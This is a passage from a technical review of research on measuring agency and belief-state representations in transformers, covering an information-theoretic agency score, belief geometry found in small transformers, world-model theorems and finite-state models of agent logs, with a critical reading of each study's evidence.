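The limit is 1/2 without actions and 1/3 if the actions have as much entropy as the observations. It depends only on how varied the actions are, so it is the same whether a planner, a coin or a timer selects them. A machine on a timer scores exactly 1/3 if the phase of its cycle determines its position, command and next position.

They calculated P for three kinds of system. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that 21 trained controllers operated in turn, scored 0.33 ± 0.02. The third was a set of conversations, 4,574 turns in all, between a small language model and three larger ones. A follow-up paper, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), gives the conversations' score as 0.275 and treats a value near 1/3 as a signature of agents whose actions respond to observations.

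The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a timer can get the same score. The pendulum and HalfCheetah also differ in ways other than whether an agent is present. The pendulum's readings were a millisecond apart, so each was easy to predict from the last.

Short samples can also produce a value of 1/3. HalfCheetah's scores came from windows of 300 steps, with each variable sorted into three bins and the variables grouped by body part. Even a group of six variables has 729 possible combinations, more than the number of steps in a window. If every observation and every action in a window were different, all the entropies and the shared information would equal log₂ 300, and P would be 1/3 even for random data. HalfCheetah's windows were not that extreme, but the follow-up reports no analysis of how the bins and window length affect the result.

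P may be more useful as an alarm. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues disturbed HalfCheetah with noise, pushes or stronger gravity. An alarm based on P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. An alarm based on reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows. The first alarm went off if any of its four quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value, so it had four chances to go off where the reward alarm had one. Each trial had about 700 windows after the disturbance began. If normally distributed, each quantity would cross its threshold by chance in about two of those windows, and the follow-up includes no dedicated test for false alarms.

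In the conversations, the measures detected every inserted contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark. P matched a standard measure of textual similarity in 85% of the test conditions, but another model's quality ratings in only 44%. A sudden change in P is therefore evidence that an interaction has changed, though the agent may still be pursuing the same goal.

### Agency without a goal

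A low P is not the whole of the 2026 definition of agency, which has three conditions:

- Choice: H(A | S) > 0, so the observation does not fully determine the action.
- Effect: I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action carries information about the outcome beyond what the observation gives.
- Asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) is not zero, so predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

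The four controllers from the room with the faulty switch provide a test, with S as the room's state before the action and S′ as its state at the next step:

| Controller | P | Choice (bits) | Effect (bits) | ΔH (bits) | Agent by this definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Waiter | 0.266 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Coin-tosser | 0.177 | 1 | 0.531 | −1 | yes |
| Alternator | 0.177 | 1 | 0.531 | −1 | yes |

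Under this definition, the coin-tosser and the alternator are agents, but the goal-seeker, the only one of the three with a goal, is not. The goal-seeker fails the choice condition because it always takes the right action for the state it sees. It also fails the effect condition, because its action follows from the observation and so adds no information to it. A controller can become an agent by getting worse at its task. For example, the careless goal-seeker, which pushes only half the time when it sees 0, meets all three conditions.

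In a steady state, the asymmetry condition adds nothing to the choice condition. The formula for ΔH simplifies to H(S′) − H(S, A), and when S and S′ have the same entropy, this equals −H(A | S), which is the choice condition's measure with a minus sign. The pendulum's ΔH is therefore almost zero because it has no actions, and HalfCheetah's −0.56 means that its binned actions had about 0.56 bits of entropy for a given binned observation. The two papers interpret the negative sign in opposite ways. The formula supports the original interpretation, that more uncertainty remains when inferring backwards.

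Hafez and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement-learning agents and language models have agency but not intelligence, which in their definition also requires a system to monitor and adapt its own interaction. They say language models have choice because the models pick words at random from a range of likely ones. An operator can turn this randomness off, so that the model always picks the most likely word. The same model would then fail the choice condition, even if it did the same task just as well.

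## Transformers that track hidden states

The measures so far use only what a system observed and did. Researchers can also examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out whether they track something the network can't observe directly. Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the kind behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence in layers and uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions. Each position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output.

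### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. An observer who knows how the source works can track its state by updating a belief state after each token, as the controller with the unreliable sensor did after each reading. The mixed-state presentation of the source consists of all the belief states the observer can reach and the tokens that lead from one to the next.

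Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Most of the experiments below use a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the original version stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

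To update its probabilities, the observer first accounts for the chance that the source has moved, by changing each state's probability p to 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p. It then multiplies each new probability by the chance that the state would emit the observed token, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Before the first token, each state has probability 1/3. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is a B, the source may first change state, which shifts the belief to (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). Multiplying by each state's chance of producing a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). Dividing by their sum, 0.1632, gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

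| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. Each token maps the set of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The beliefs therefore form a fractal, with triangular clusters inside triangular clusters. The points in this fractal represent Mess3's infinitely many causal states.

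### The first experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal inside a small transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They trained it only to predict the next token in sequences from Mess3, so it never received the hidden states or the correct beliefs.

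After training, they calculated the correct belief b for every possible input and recorded the network's activations a. They then used linear regression to find the best map of the form

b ≈ Wa + c

This map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream has 195 adjustable values, while there are 59,049 possible ten-token inputs. The map is therefore far too simple to produce a detailed fractal unless the activations already contain one. Its output closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

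The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

Still, Mess3 is an easier test than the intricate picture makes it look. If b is the probability of state 1, the next token is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659b. The forecast for the next token therefore determines the belief, so any network that predicts well must have this information near its output. The experiment shows that the information is also arranged linearly, which was not guaranteed because the network's output layer works with logarithms of probabilities.

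The second source was the random-random-XOR process from the first section, in which each pair of coin tosses determines the symbol after it. It is a harder test because different beliefs often give the same forecast for the next token. An observer can reach 36 beliefs about the process's five hidden states. Shai and colleagues recovered these beliefs from the activations of all layers together, but could not recover them from any single layer. The correct distances between pairs of beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances they recovered from the network, while differences in next-token forecasts accounted for 31%.

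The evidence against overfitting is weaker for the XOR process. The shuffling test and the split into 20% and 80% were done on Mess3. For XOR, the regression had at least 256 numbers available per input, and the process can produce at most 512 different sequences of ten symbols.

### Why the network keeps distinctions it doesn't need yet

Suppose one observer of the XOR process knows that the first coin toss comes next, and another knows that the first toss was a 0 and that the second comes next. Both give 0 and 1 equal chances of being the next token. If it is a 0, the first observer is now waiting for the second toss and still gives equal chances, while the second observer has seen two tosses that agree and is certain that another 0 will follow. If they had treated their situations as the same because their first forecasts matched, at least one of them would now predict badly.

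The training score counts errors at every position, so it rewards a network for keeping information that affects only later tokens. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one token at a time and passes on only a summary, has to keep this information in its summary. The argument is less strict for a transformer, because later positions can use attention to get information from earlier ones. Shai and colleagues therefore tested whether transformers contain these beliefs about hidden states.

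Their explanation also accounts for the spread across layers. The last layer only has to predict the next token, so distinctions that don't affect this prediction can disappear before the output. Someone who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network never represented them.

Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the XOR process perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

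### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. Attention instead processes all positions at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a network can do within this constraint. In their approximation, each token makes a separate correction to the initial belief, as if it were the only token seen:

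P(state now) + Σ [P(state now | token s) − P(state now)], summed over all tokens s so far

In one of their versions of Mess3, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x = 0.15 and emits the matching token with probability 0.6. A token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x = 0.55 at every further step. After the tokens A and B, adding the separate corrections gives the belief (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while the exact update gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The approximation is close, but it leaves out how each token changes the other's effect.

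Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximation in one-layer transformers. The attention weight on a token fell by about the predicted factor with each step of distance and hardly depended on which token it was. Directly after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the approximation. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed this shape into the correct one. The match was good when the probability of the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and worse outside that range.

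If x is greater than 1/3, the source is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay, so the factor 1 − 3x is negative and a token's correction changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicted that a transformer with a single attention head (one unit that computes such weights) would be unable to represent the corrections, and it did predict worse. With a second head, the network could combine positive and negative contributions, and it learned the predicted solution. These results are better evidence of a mechanism than a good linear fit, because they connect the beliefs to specific parts of the network.

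### Other networks and larger worlds

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same belief geometry in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. Besides Mess3, they used two sources, Bloch Walk and Moon, that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Bloch Walk needs only one quantum bit of memory. Moon needs a still more general kind of model, in which beliefs are vectors that need not be probabilities. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so "quantum" refers only to the geometry of the beliefs.

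Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the corresponding angles recovered from the networks. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three sources. For Bloch Walk and Moon, they repeated the comparison using beliefs from an approximate model with a memory of only three tokens, and the R² was between 0.36 and 0.56. Networks with random weights did not show this geometry.

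Beliefs about a realistic world would need far more dimensions. If a world has ten independent parts with three states each, tracking the probability of every combination takes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while tracking each part separately takes only 20. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of belief a network learns. They ran five small sources in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate sources.

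A joint belief about this world has 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs have 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations; a joint belief would have needed 135. A network with room for the full joint belief gave a similar result. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes beliefs about the parts depend on one another, so that keeping them separate loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and later added more at higher noise levels. In these sources, however, the forecast for the next token determines the belief about each part, so the experiment shows how networks arrange beliefs but doesn't repeat the harder test with the XOR process.

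*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied walks on a grid that must end at a given point after 20 steps. Predicting such a walk requires knowing only the walker's position and the time. Position and time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the transformers' activations directly after attention. This was true even when obstacles gave three positions the same possible next steps but different later futures. The study's 60 recurrent networks predicted equally well. Linear probes could recover position and time from them too, but these networks mixed the two with other information.

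That result qualifies Riechers and colleagues' claim that the geometry is the same in all architectures. They tested whether a linear map can recover the beliefs from the activations. The grid study also tested whether the beliefs account for most of the activations. A network can pass the first test and fail the second if its beliefs are a small part of what it represents.

The walkers show that behaviour can look goal-directed without agency. Each one reaches its endpoint exactly on time because the researchers drew its walk at random from all those that end at that point, not because it chose its steps.

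### Language models and game players

Nobody can list the hidden states of natural language or calculate the correct beliefs about them. Shai and colleagues also expect that the full simplex of beliefs would be too large for the residual stream. Researchers therefore either add their own hidden variable to the text or search the activations for shapes that look like beliefs.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that the geometry also forms in large language models from the text in the prompt, without further training. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a known variable in text that resembles ordinary writing, to make the test more realistic. Tests with a planted variable can show that a language model is able to track a hidden state, but not which hidden states, such as the user's intentions, it tracks in everyday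 use.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained language models in which no known structure had been planted. It used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and looked for groups of components that form a simplex. A group can look like a simplex without representing uncertainty if each component covers a different range of one variable. Only one group was supported both by its ability to predict and by an experiment that changed the activations.

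There is even less evidence on agents. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) used linear probes to look for beliefs in transformers that model games of chance, but these networks had also learned by predicting tokens. No experiment in this section trained an agent through rewards and then looked for belief geometry inside it. In 2024, Shai and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a promising direction.

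### Beliefs without a goal

Mess3 has no goal, and the networks trained on it only predict its next token. These networks still have the full belief geometry, so this geometry can't be sufficient evidence of agency. It isn't necessary either, since the goal-seeker with the exact sensor needed no memory.

When the sensor is unreliable, a good controller and a system that only forecasts the readings both need a belief about the room, and a probe could find the same belief in both. Rosas and colleagues show why the mathematics does not separate the two cases. A belief about an environment depends on past actions and observations, and if the actions have no influence on the environment, it reduces to a passive observer's belief about a hidden Markov model. Neither belief is defined in terms of outcomes the system prefers.

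Finding a belief with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, researchers can replace one belief in the activations with another and check whether the output changes accordingly, as *Beliefs in feedback* did for transformers trained on interacting agents. This shows whether the belief affects a predictor's forecast, but for an agent, researchers would also have to check whether the belief affects the action.

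### When competence requires a predictive model

A separate approach is to infer what an agent must contain from what it can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning estimates of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

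The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the current state exactly. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine each probability P with an error of at most

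√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the room with the faulty switch and the exact sensor, a chance flip occurs with probability 0.1. If an agent can handle goals with 201 sub-goals and always reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate, its choices reveal the flip probability to within about 0.03. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may have almost no information about rare events.

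The proof offers the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose the agent has to make 20 attempts at waiting in state 1, and must commit beforehand either to the light going off at most k times or to it going off more than k times. With a flip probability of 0.1, "more than k" is the better choice for k = 0 and k = 1, and "at most k" is better from k = 2 onwards. An outsider who sees only where the agent switches can estimate the flip probability as (2 − ½)/20 = 0.075. With 200 attempts, the same method gives 0.0975.

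This result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate outcome. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on such goals gives no useful bounds on any individual probability. The original goal-seeker is an example, because its rule is the best one whether the switch misfires 1% or 40% of the time. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives a similar example of a thermostat that turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it.

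In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues relaxed the requirement that agents be competent at every goal. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would also meet the conditions, and an outsider could extract the same probabilities from it.

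### Competence when part of the world is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the whole state, which is when beliefs matter. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extended the results to this case. It also allowed agents that choose at random and assumed only good average performance on a specified set of tests. In each test, the agent bets on whether certain observations will follow a given sequence of actions.

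Suppose an agent bets on an event that has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and both histories end with the same observation. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it has to bet the same way after both, so it wins half of its bets on average, while the best possible rate is 0.8. Its regret, or relative shortfall, is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%. An agent with an average regret of 3.75% can therefore confuse at most a tenth of such pairs. To bet well, an agent must remember the relevant differences between histories.

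How much memory this requires depends on the tests. In the room with the unreliable sensor, ignoring the past lowers performance by less than 7.5% from the best possible (74% of the time in state 1, against less than 80%), so a system can score fairly well there without having any belief.

Nayebi also proved limits on what an outsider can learn. A simple bet shows only whether the agent considers an event more or less likely than not, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 can lead to the same bet. To estimate the probability, the outsider has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. Even then, the choices concern only observable events, and different hidden mechanisms could produce the same choices.

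Another of his results resembles the uniqueness theorem for causal states. If two agents make almost no mistakes on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the confident bets require, their memories divide the histories the same way. Unlike causal states, these memories separate histories only where the tests reward different decisions.

But these theorems don't distinguish agents from predictors. In Nayebi's bets under partial observation, the test prescribes the actions and the agent chooses only the bet. A forecasting program with no goal could do equally well if someone converted its probabilities into bets. The results show that certain kinds of competence require predictive information, whether or not the system has a goal.

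### What a search for beliefs could establish

If researchers found belief geometry in an agent, they would know which hidden circumstances its activations distinguish. To connect the beliefs to a goal, they could change the beliefs and observe the agent's actions. For example, they could take three networks that track the light in the room with the unreliable sensor and change each network's belief from "probably on" to "probably off". A network that seeks light should then push the switch, one that seeks darkness should stop pushing it, and a forecaster, which has no switch, would change its forecast. As with the earlier interventions, the researchers would have to vary the situation to rule out a learned reflex.

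A failed search is harder to interpret. The beliefs may be nonlinear, spread across layers or compressed, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong hidden states. The agent's performance can help explain the failure. If it does well on many tests that require distinguishing certain histories, the information must be available to it somewhere, and the probe has missed it. If it does badly, the information may be absent. For example, a network that copied the alternator would not need a belief about the light.

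## Transformers trained on interacting agents

The hidden sources in the previous section did not react to one another. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a chain of five sources in which each reacted to the ones before it, and the network again kept separate beliefs about them. But influence in the chain ran only one way, whereas an agent and its environment influence each other, as do two agents that exchange messages.

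In *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri, Rosas and Boyd trained small transformers on logs of two-way interactions between what they call agents. Each agent is a small random machine that turns inputs into outputs and has no goal.

### Two machines in a loop

The main experiment connects Mess3, a machine with three hidden states and three symbols, to fractal2, a machine with two of each. Each machine's output is the other's input and determines which version of the other machine runs at that step. For example, one symbol from fractal2 makes Mess3 run its original version, and the other makes it run the noisier version that Piotrowski and colleagues used.

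Each token was a pair of symbols, one from each machine, so there were six possible tokens. The transformer had four layers and learned to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had two parts or that there were two machines.

To predict the next pair, an observer needs beliefs about both machines. Mess3 has three states. The machines take turns, so fractal2's symbol for the next pair is already fixed by the time the observer has read the current one. The belief about fractal2 therefore covers four possibilities, one for each combination of its two states and two possible pending symbols. Together the machines have 3 × 4 = 12 configurations, so a joint belief about them takes 11 numbers. Separate beliefs take 2 numbers for Mess3 and 3 for fractal2, or 5 in total.

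### Why the beliefs stay separate

An example with two simpler machines, each with one hidden bit, shows why separate beliefs are enough. The reporter sends the value of its bit, with an error one time in five. The relay's bit never changes. If it is 0, the relay passes on what it receives, and if it is 1, the relay inverts it, in both cases with an error one time in ten. The reporter flips its bit whenever it receives a 1 from the relay.

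Suppose that all four combinations of the bits are equally likely at first, and that the reporter sends a 1 and the relay sends a 1. The reporter's message is four times as likely if the reporter's bit is 1, whatever the relay's bit is. The relay's message is nine times as likely if the relay's bit is 0, whatever the reporter's bit is, because the observer knows what the relay received. The joint probabilities are then:

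| | Reporter's bit is 0 | Reporter's bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relay's bit is 0 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Relay's bit is 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Every entry is a product, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the observer only has to remember 0.9 for the relay and 0.8 for the reporter. The reporter now flips its bit because it received a 1. The observer also saw that 1, so it can update its belief about the reporter without changing its belief about the relay.

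Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this holds for any two such machines. The table that updates the joint belief after a pair (x, y) has the form

V(xy) = T(y|x) ⊗ U(x|y)

The ⊗ means that each entry of V is an entry of T's table times an entry of U's table, which also records U's pending symbol. If the joint belief is a product before the update, it is a product afterwards.

The machines must start out uncorrelated. If someone had set both bits to the same random value, evidence about one would also be evidence about the other, and separate beliefs about each bit would lose that connection. Two language-model agents that received the same unseen instructions would be correlated in this way. Shai and colleagues note that a slight initial correlation fades as observations accumulate.

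### Finding and changing the beliefs

After training, the researchers fitted linear maps from the network's final-layer activations to the correct beliefs about each machine. On sequences not used for fitting, the maps accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in the beliefs (R² ≥ 0.992). When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the maps accounted for almost none of the variation.

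Training explains only part of this score. When the researchers swapped the machines' roles, R² was at least 0.83 before training and above 0.99 after it. An untrained network's activations still depend on the tokens it receives, and the last few tokens probably reveal much of the correct belief.

To test whether the network uses the beliefs, the researchers replaced its belief about one machine with the belief from another sequence. They left the belief about the other machine alone. They then compared the network's output with a target, the exact prediction for this mixture of beliefs:

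gap closed = 1 − D(edited output, target) / D(unedited output, target)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The edit closed about 98% of the gap. When the researchers moved a belief partway towards its replacement, the prediction also moved partway, even if no real sequence would lead to that belief.

The edit worked only after the researchers changed their method. Some of the maps from activations to beliefs relied on weak signals that correlated with the beliefs but had little effect on the output, so a high R² was not enough to show where to intervene. The researchers instead fitted a map from beliefs to activations and used it to write the new belief. They made the edit after the last layer, just before the network converts its activations into a prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the output depends on the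 two beliefs separately, but not that the earlier layers compute with them.

Steering failed for one kind of machine, the simple nonunifilar source. It has two states and emits a 1 only when it returns from the second to the first, so an observer who sees a run of 0s can't be sure which state it is in. When Mess3 acted first in a loop with this source, changing the belief about Mess3 closed 74% of the gap between the output and the target, and changing the belief about the nonunifilar source closed 90%. With the order reversed, changing the belief about the nonunifilar source closed 69%. Changing the belief about Mess3 gave −41%, meaning the edit moved the output further from the target. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the other belief raised this to only 14%. In every other set-up, the original edit closed more than 96%. The researchers have no explanation for the failures,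 and the amount of overlap between the two beliefs in the activations doesn't account for them.

### From two machines to five

The advantage of separate beliefs grows with the number of machines. In the "telephone" network, each machine's output goes to the next machine, and the last machine's output goes to the first. Each machine is a version of Mess3 with three states and three possible pending symbols, so a belief about it covers nine possibilities and takes eight numbers to specify. For N machines, separate beliefs take 8N numbers in total, while a joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1.

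| Machines | Separate beliefs (8N) | Joint belief (9ᴺ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

These are upper limits, because beliefs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variation. With three, four and five machines, the network's activations needed the same number of dimensions as the separate beliefs, to within one. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions, which is 2.5 to 11 times as many, but this difference is far smaller than the table suggests.

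With five machines, the residual stream also contained only 120 numbers, which left few alternatives to representing separate beliefs. The three-machine case is better evidence that training favours separate beliefs, because the residual stream could easily have held 19 dimensions. Networks half and twice as wide gave similar results for three machines.

### Hiding one machine's actions

Separate beliefs are enough only if the observer sees what both machines send. Suppose that an observer of the reporter and the relay sees only the relay's messages, and the first is a 1. The relay may have passed on a 1 or inverted a 0. Taking the errors into account, the probabilities are:

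| | Reporter's bit is 0 | Reporter's bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relay's bit is 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Relay's bit is 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Each bit on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so separate beliefs about them would contain no information. But the bits differ with probability 0.74. The reporter receives the 1 and flips its bit, so the bits now match with probability 0.74, and the relay's next message is a 1 with probability 0.38. An observer with only separate beliefs would put this probability at 0.5. The observer has to track the bits jointly to predict well, even though it sees fewer symbols.

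Ehrlich and colleagues measured this effect with two machines, each with five states and three symbols. They calculated the exact beliefs for one random version of the machines. Eight dimensions contained 95% of the variation when both machines' symbols were visible, but 22 were needed when either machine's symbols were hidden.

For each of five random versions of the machines, they then trained one transformer on both machines' symbols and two others on the symbols of one machine each.

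| Symbols the transformer saw | Dimensions for 95% of the variation, mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines' | 16 | 10–21 |
| Only one machine's | 28 | 12–42 |
| Only the other machine's | 27 | 23–34 |

In all ten comparisons, the transformer that saw less needed more dimensions, although in one case the difference was only two. All fifteen transformers predicted about as well as possible from what they saw, so poor training doesn't explain the result. But the measurement is rough. At a threshold of 80% of the variation, the means were 5.8, 6.4 and 6.2, with no consistent difference. The fully informed transformers also used twice as many dimensions as the exact beliefs, so the count includes more than the beliefs.

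### Reading part of a log

Logs of AI agents are often incomplete in this way. An analyst may have a language-model agent's tool calls but not the results, or one agent's messages but not the replies. States reconstructed from such a record describe the visible and hidden parties together, so their complexity is not the agent's own, as with the joint process. The same applies to the internal states of a network trained on the partial record. Baltieri and colleagues recommend that researchers specify whether a network's internal state is a state of the environment, the agent or their interaction before calling it a belief.

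A partial log can even show memory when neither machine has any. Suppose one machine copies its input, and the other emits a 1 after receiving a 0, and a 0 or 1 with equal probability after receiving a 1. The second machine's outputs then form the golden mean process, with C = 0.918 bits. This memory comes from the loop, because the first machine returns each output to the second as its next input. An analyst who could also see the inputs would find that each machine has only one causal state.

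Hiding symbols can make a log more or less complex. In the room with the faulty switch, the alternator's full log has a C of 2 bits, while its actions alone have a C of 1 bit. An analyst who doesn't know what is missing from a log can't tell whether the omission has raised or lowered C.

### Any log can be written as two agents in a loop

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove a feedback universality theorem, by which any joint process of two sequences could be produced by some pair of machines connected in a loop. So although the network separated the two machines based on their log, finding a similar split elsewhere would not by itself show that the data came from two agents.

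The proof builds the log one symbol at a time. By the chain rule of probability,

P(whole log) = Π P(yₜ | earlier pairs) × Π P(xₜ | yₜ, earlier pairs)

The first product is a rule for choosing each y from what came before, so it can serve as one machine. The second is a rule for choosing each x, so it can serve as the other. Neither rule uses future inputs, and Boyd and colleagues had already proved that every such rule has a machine that can carry it out. In their proof, the machine stores its entire history in memory.

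The theorem therefore applies even to logs that nobody would attribute to two agents. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes each result in two columns. The log can be split into one "agent" that tosses the coin and another that copies the result, but it fits equally well with the roles reversed. For this reason, *Beliefs in feedback* does not treat the existence of a split as evidence that the parts are really distinct. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) similarly concludes that a system's internal dynamics may fit several interpretations of it as a reasoner without determining which is correct.

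If influence is assumed to run only one way, a log can rule out a proposed split into inputs and outputs. Boyd and colleagues define the acausality of a split as the information that past outputs give about future inputs beyond what past inputs give. If the inputs drive the outputs and nothing flows back, this quantity is zero. Suppose a machine tosses a coin at each step and its environment echoes the result one step later. Each output then reveals the next input, which adds one bit of acausality per step and rules out a one-way split with the echo as the input. The same log is consistent with a feedback loop, however, and the test cannot rule out any split once feedback is allowed.

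### Small parts are not necessarily agents

One reply is that only some splits are compact. A machine that stores its history may have to distinguish 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) sequences of eight tokens, while Mess3 has three states. Most processes don't split into parts that small, so finding a compact split reveals something about the log. Ehrlich and colleagues take this view and say that a split's usefulness depends on how complex its parts are.

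But compactness is evidence of modularity, meaning that the process has parts with their own states, and many modular systems contain no agents. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover whose battery powers a heater and whose temperature changes how efficiently the battery works. Two small machines in a loop could describe this system well, but neither the battery nor the temperature has a goal.

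An analyst who looks for the most compact description can also miss a system that has a goal. The goal-seeker's log from the room with the faulty switch has the same statistics as flips of a biased coin, so the analyst would have no reason to separate the controller from the room.

Separate beliefs inside a network are even weaker evidence, because the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained learned separate beliefs first, even when noise made those beliefs only approximately correct. A network may therefore represent a process as more cleanly divided into parts than it is.

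One could also require each part to be the best policy for some goal. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only best policy for some environment and goal. The alternator meets this standard as easily as the goal-seeker, since a task could reward following the alternator's timetable. The machines in the transformer experiments choose their outputs at random, so they are not the only best policy for any goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this kind of optimality can distinguish agents from other systems.

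### Known answers

The experiments used small transformers, short artificial sequences and machines whose correct beliefs the researchers could calculate. They needed these beliefs to fit the maps, choose the replacement beliefs and define the target predictions. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for the log of a real language-model agent.

Work on larger models has not removed the need to know the correct beliefs in advance. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3.5-9B, but with single sources whose correct beliefs were known. A map fitted to one version of a source worked poorly on a dissimilar version. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* searched for such geometries without knowing the correct beliefs, and only 3 of its 13 candidate groups passed the main test on samples near the corners of the simplex.

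Even a reliable search might not give a unique answer, because the same process can have several compact splits. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which of them a transformer would learn.

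## Finite-state models of language-model agents' logs

A language-model agent that uses tools, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, leaves a log of messages, tool calls and results. An analyst can fit a small model to such a log without knowing the hidden states behind it. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve public collections of logs in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Their model is a finite-state automaton, a diagram in which each activity leads from one state to the next.

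### From messages to states

The method first turns each message into an activity symbol. For a tool call, the symbol is usually the tool's name. For an ordinary message, it is the sender's role and the type of content. Each of the twelve collections has between 6 and 42 different symbols.

Suppose that 100 runs of a coding agent all produce the same log:

user, search, edit, search, execute

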